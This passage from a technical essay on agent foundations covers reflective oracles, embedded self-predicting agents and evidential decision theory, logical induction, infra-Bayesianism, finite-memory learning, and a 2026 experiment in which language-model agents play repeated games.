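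Wyeth and colleagues construct a much larger class, which contains every strategy that a machine can compute with random bits and a given reflective oracle. Some machines never produce an answer, so the oracle assigns the missing probability to the available actions. An agent can then form a prior over the whole class. The class contains both a strategy that represents this prior and a best response to it, so the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself, which AIXI's cannot.

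Bayesian players with such priors approach a Nash equilibrium if they know the game and see each other's actions. If they don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore actions that a purely Bayesian agent might avoid. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response then approaches 1, even if the players did not initially know that the others existed.

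These results are compatible with John Nachbar's theorem that no class of strategies can meet several natural requirements together, because the oracle class fails one of them. That requirement is that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only chooses actions that the random strategy would choose with at least some fixed probability. In the oracle class, a strategy can consult the oracle about a different machine at each step and do the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the class eventually chooses an action that this strategy would not.

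Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty. Rational players in Matching Pennies randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost always make the values unequal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class rules out arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

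Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer without showing how close they are. For example, a program can run a pattern in the Game of Life and guess that it will survive forever, changing the guess only if the pattern dies. The guess is eventually right for every pattern, but while a pattern is alive, nobody can be sure that it will stay alive. The learning theorems also give no useful limit on how long the players take to learn.

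The players must also share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues replace dualistic agents like AIXI with embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own future actions along with its observations.

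Its own choices can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose that two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is, it expects 3r from cooperating and

r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

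from defecting. Cooperation is better if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Evaluating actions this way is called evidential decision theory. An agent that uses causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it treats the other agent's choice as fixed. Defecting then always gains 1 or 2, so the agent defects even against an exact copy of itself.

Meulemans and colleagues give their universal agents a prior that favors universes with short descriptions. If each of two agents has a 1,000-bit program, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs usually takes about 2,000. A universe with two copies therefore gets far more weight than any particular universe with two unrelated agents. Because there are also far more universes with unrelated agents, the prior doesn't make the agent certain that others resemble it,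 but it does make the agent's actions informative about the others' actions.

If these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. An agent that always cooperates with its twin never learns whether the twin would have matched a defection, so its estimate of r may depend on its prior indefinitely.

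Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to get a grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes. Their framework therefore makes self-prediction consistent but not practical. Wyeth and colleagues also use an oracle to reach a similar result for an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them.

### Logical induction

An agent may know the rules and starting pattern of a Game of Life but not have had time to calculate step 1,000. It is then uncertain about something that follows from what it knows. Standard Bayesian theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires a probability of 0 or 1 for anything the agent's information logically determines, however long the calculation would take.

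Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 to deal with this problem. Each day, the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by setting prices for shares in them. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if false. The traders are all betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time and whose trades vary continuously with the prices. The agent succeeds if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

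Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it adds a few more traders, limits how much each can lose and combines them into a single trader. It then finds prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist for the same reason that self-consistent forecasts exist when people's reactions are continuous.

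A trader can correct the agent's mistakes without a complete hypothesis about the world. In the stream 1 0 1 0…, suppose the two-hypothesis agent bought and sold shares at its stated probabilities. A trader could buy a share in 1 at every odd step for $0.50 and sell one at every even step for about $0.56. It would win every bet and gain about $1.06 every two steps, without limit. An agent that satisfies the standard can't allow this, so it has to learn the pattern.

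Logical inductors can also handle some statements about themselves. One example is "today's price of this statement is below $0.30". If the price is below $0.30, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the prices converge to $0.30.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, so an inductor's probabilities may be poor for a very long time. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theory also covers what to believe rather than how to act.

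The algorithm also takes longer to run than any of its traders. One reader of the online essay *Embedded World-Models* sees this as a general flaw in such theories, because the ideal rule is always more powerful than the practical strategies it evaluates. An agent limited to those strategies can't follow the rule. Another reader replies that chess programs can't search every possible game either, yet they play well by searching a few moves ahead. An impossible ideal can therefore suggest a useful method, but the ideal's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the method, which needs its own proof or test.

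### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real world's distribution is in the set. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favorable distribution in the set.

For the stream 1 0 1 0…, one such hypothesis could be that each successive pair of bits contains exactly one 1, in an order that may follow any rule. An agent that accepts this hypothesis forecasts 50–50 for the first bit of each pair and is certain of the second. It loses 0.5 bits per step on average, whatever determines the order, which is less than half the loss of the agent with two coin hypotheses. If it also had the hypothesis that the 1 always comes first, it could learn to predict the stream with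 almost no loss.

Updating these sets takes more care than updating ordinary beliefs. Conditioning every distribution in the set on a new observation can make an agent abandon a plan that it previously considered best. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by also tracking the reward the agent's policy would have received if the agent had observed something else.

In suitable classes of problems, the agent learns to do nearly as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides. In 2024, Kosoy proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses while learning in certain problems where it repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a set of possible outcome distributions.

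The drawback of this approach is that it makes the agent pessimistic. An agent that knows only that each pair of bits contains one 1 would pay nothing for a ticket that wins $1 if the first bit is 1, or for one that wins $1 if the first bit is 0, although it would pay up to $1 for both together. It may therefore miss many bets that are favorable in the actual world. The agent also still has no guarantee if all its hypotheses are false, although this is less likely when the hypotheses are broader sets.

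### Learning with a fixed amount of memory

Even exact Bayesian learning about two coins takes unlimited memory. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* characterizes what deterministic agents with finitely many internal states can do. In that paper, "realizability" means matching a specification. Such an agent can follow a rule only if the possible histories fall into finitely many classes, with every history in a class requiring the same future behavior. To compare the hypotheses that the probability of a 1 is 1/3 or 2/3, an agent has to know how many more 1s than 0s it has seen. As noted earlier, no finite automaton can always track this difference using its internal state alone.

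A finite agent can come close to the exact Bayesian agent by capping the count. Suppose the true probability is 2/3 and the agent caps the difference at 10 in either direction, which takes 21 memory states. It loses about 0.0002 bits per step more than a predictor that knows the probability, and raising the cap by one halves this loss. The exact Bayesian agent would lose at most one extra bit in total, but the capped agent keeps losing a little forever, because an unlucky run can always undo what it has learned.

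Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the best possible performance for a related problem in 1970. Suppose that a coin is equally likely to have either probability and the agent has to say which. With m memory states and random updates, its long-run error rate can't fall below

1/(1 + 2^(m−1)),

though it can get as close to this as the designer likes. With two states the limit is one in three, and with ten it is about one in 500.

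Finite memory also makes it hard for learners to model each other accurately. In a game with two players and two actions, suppose an opponent chooses its next action from the pair of actions played in the last round. There are four possible pairs, so the opponent has 16 possible deterministic strategies. If an agent gives them equal weight, its total excess loss is at most 4 bits. If the opponent remembers two rounds, there are 65,536 strategies and the limit is 16 bits. With three rounds, the limit is 64 bits.

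But an agent that learns which strategy it faces is not itself one of these opponents. In the one-round case, it has to remember, for each of the four pairs, whether the opponent's response is the first action, the second or still unknown. That gives 81 combinations, or up to 324 memory states if it also remembers the last pair, while each opponent needs at most four. So if two such learners faced each other, neither would have the other among its hypotheses, as would also happen with two AIXIs.

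*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each agent a finite menu of strategies that includes the opponent's actual strategy. The agent samples a strategy from the menu according to its beliefs and chooses the best response to it. If beliefs eventually concentrate on strategies that call for the same best responses as the true one, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kang avoids Nachbar's result by requiring accurate predictions only along the path the game actually follows. Kang also excludes some adversarial games, such as Matching Pennies.

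Kang tested this with a language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games with unknown and noisy payoffs. In the final rounds, agents using the menu method followed the intended cooperative pattern 73 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. Two simpler ways of prompting the same model produced that pattern 0 to 15 per cent of the time. Kang designed the menus to meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment shows how useful a grain of truth can be but does not test what happens without one.

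A reflective oracle can also be finite if it only has to answer a finite list of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if the machines in those questions consult the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times, we can find its answers by solving an ordinary finite game. Agents could store these probabilities in a table, rounding them if necessary. But someone has to identify all the relevant machines in advance, and adding a new agent may change the whole table.

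Logical induction is harder to fit into a fixed memory because it keeps adding traders and statements. Feder and colleagues' universal predictor also needs a memory that keeps growing.

Incomplete hypotheses can be much smaller than complete ones. An agent that uses the rule that each pair contains exactly one 1 needs only three memory states, one for the start of a pair and one for each possible first bit. It can also check a list of such rules by storing one extra bit per rule to record whether an observation has violated it. It needs no model of whatever determines the order of the bits, even if that includes another agent as complex as itself.
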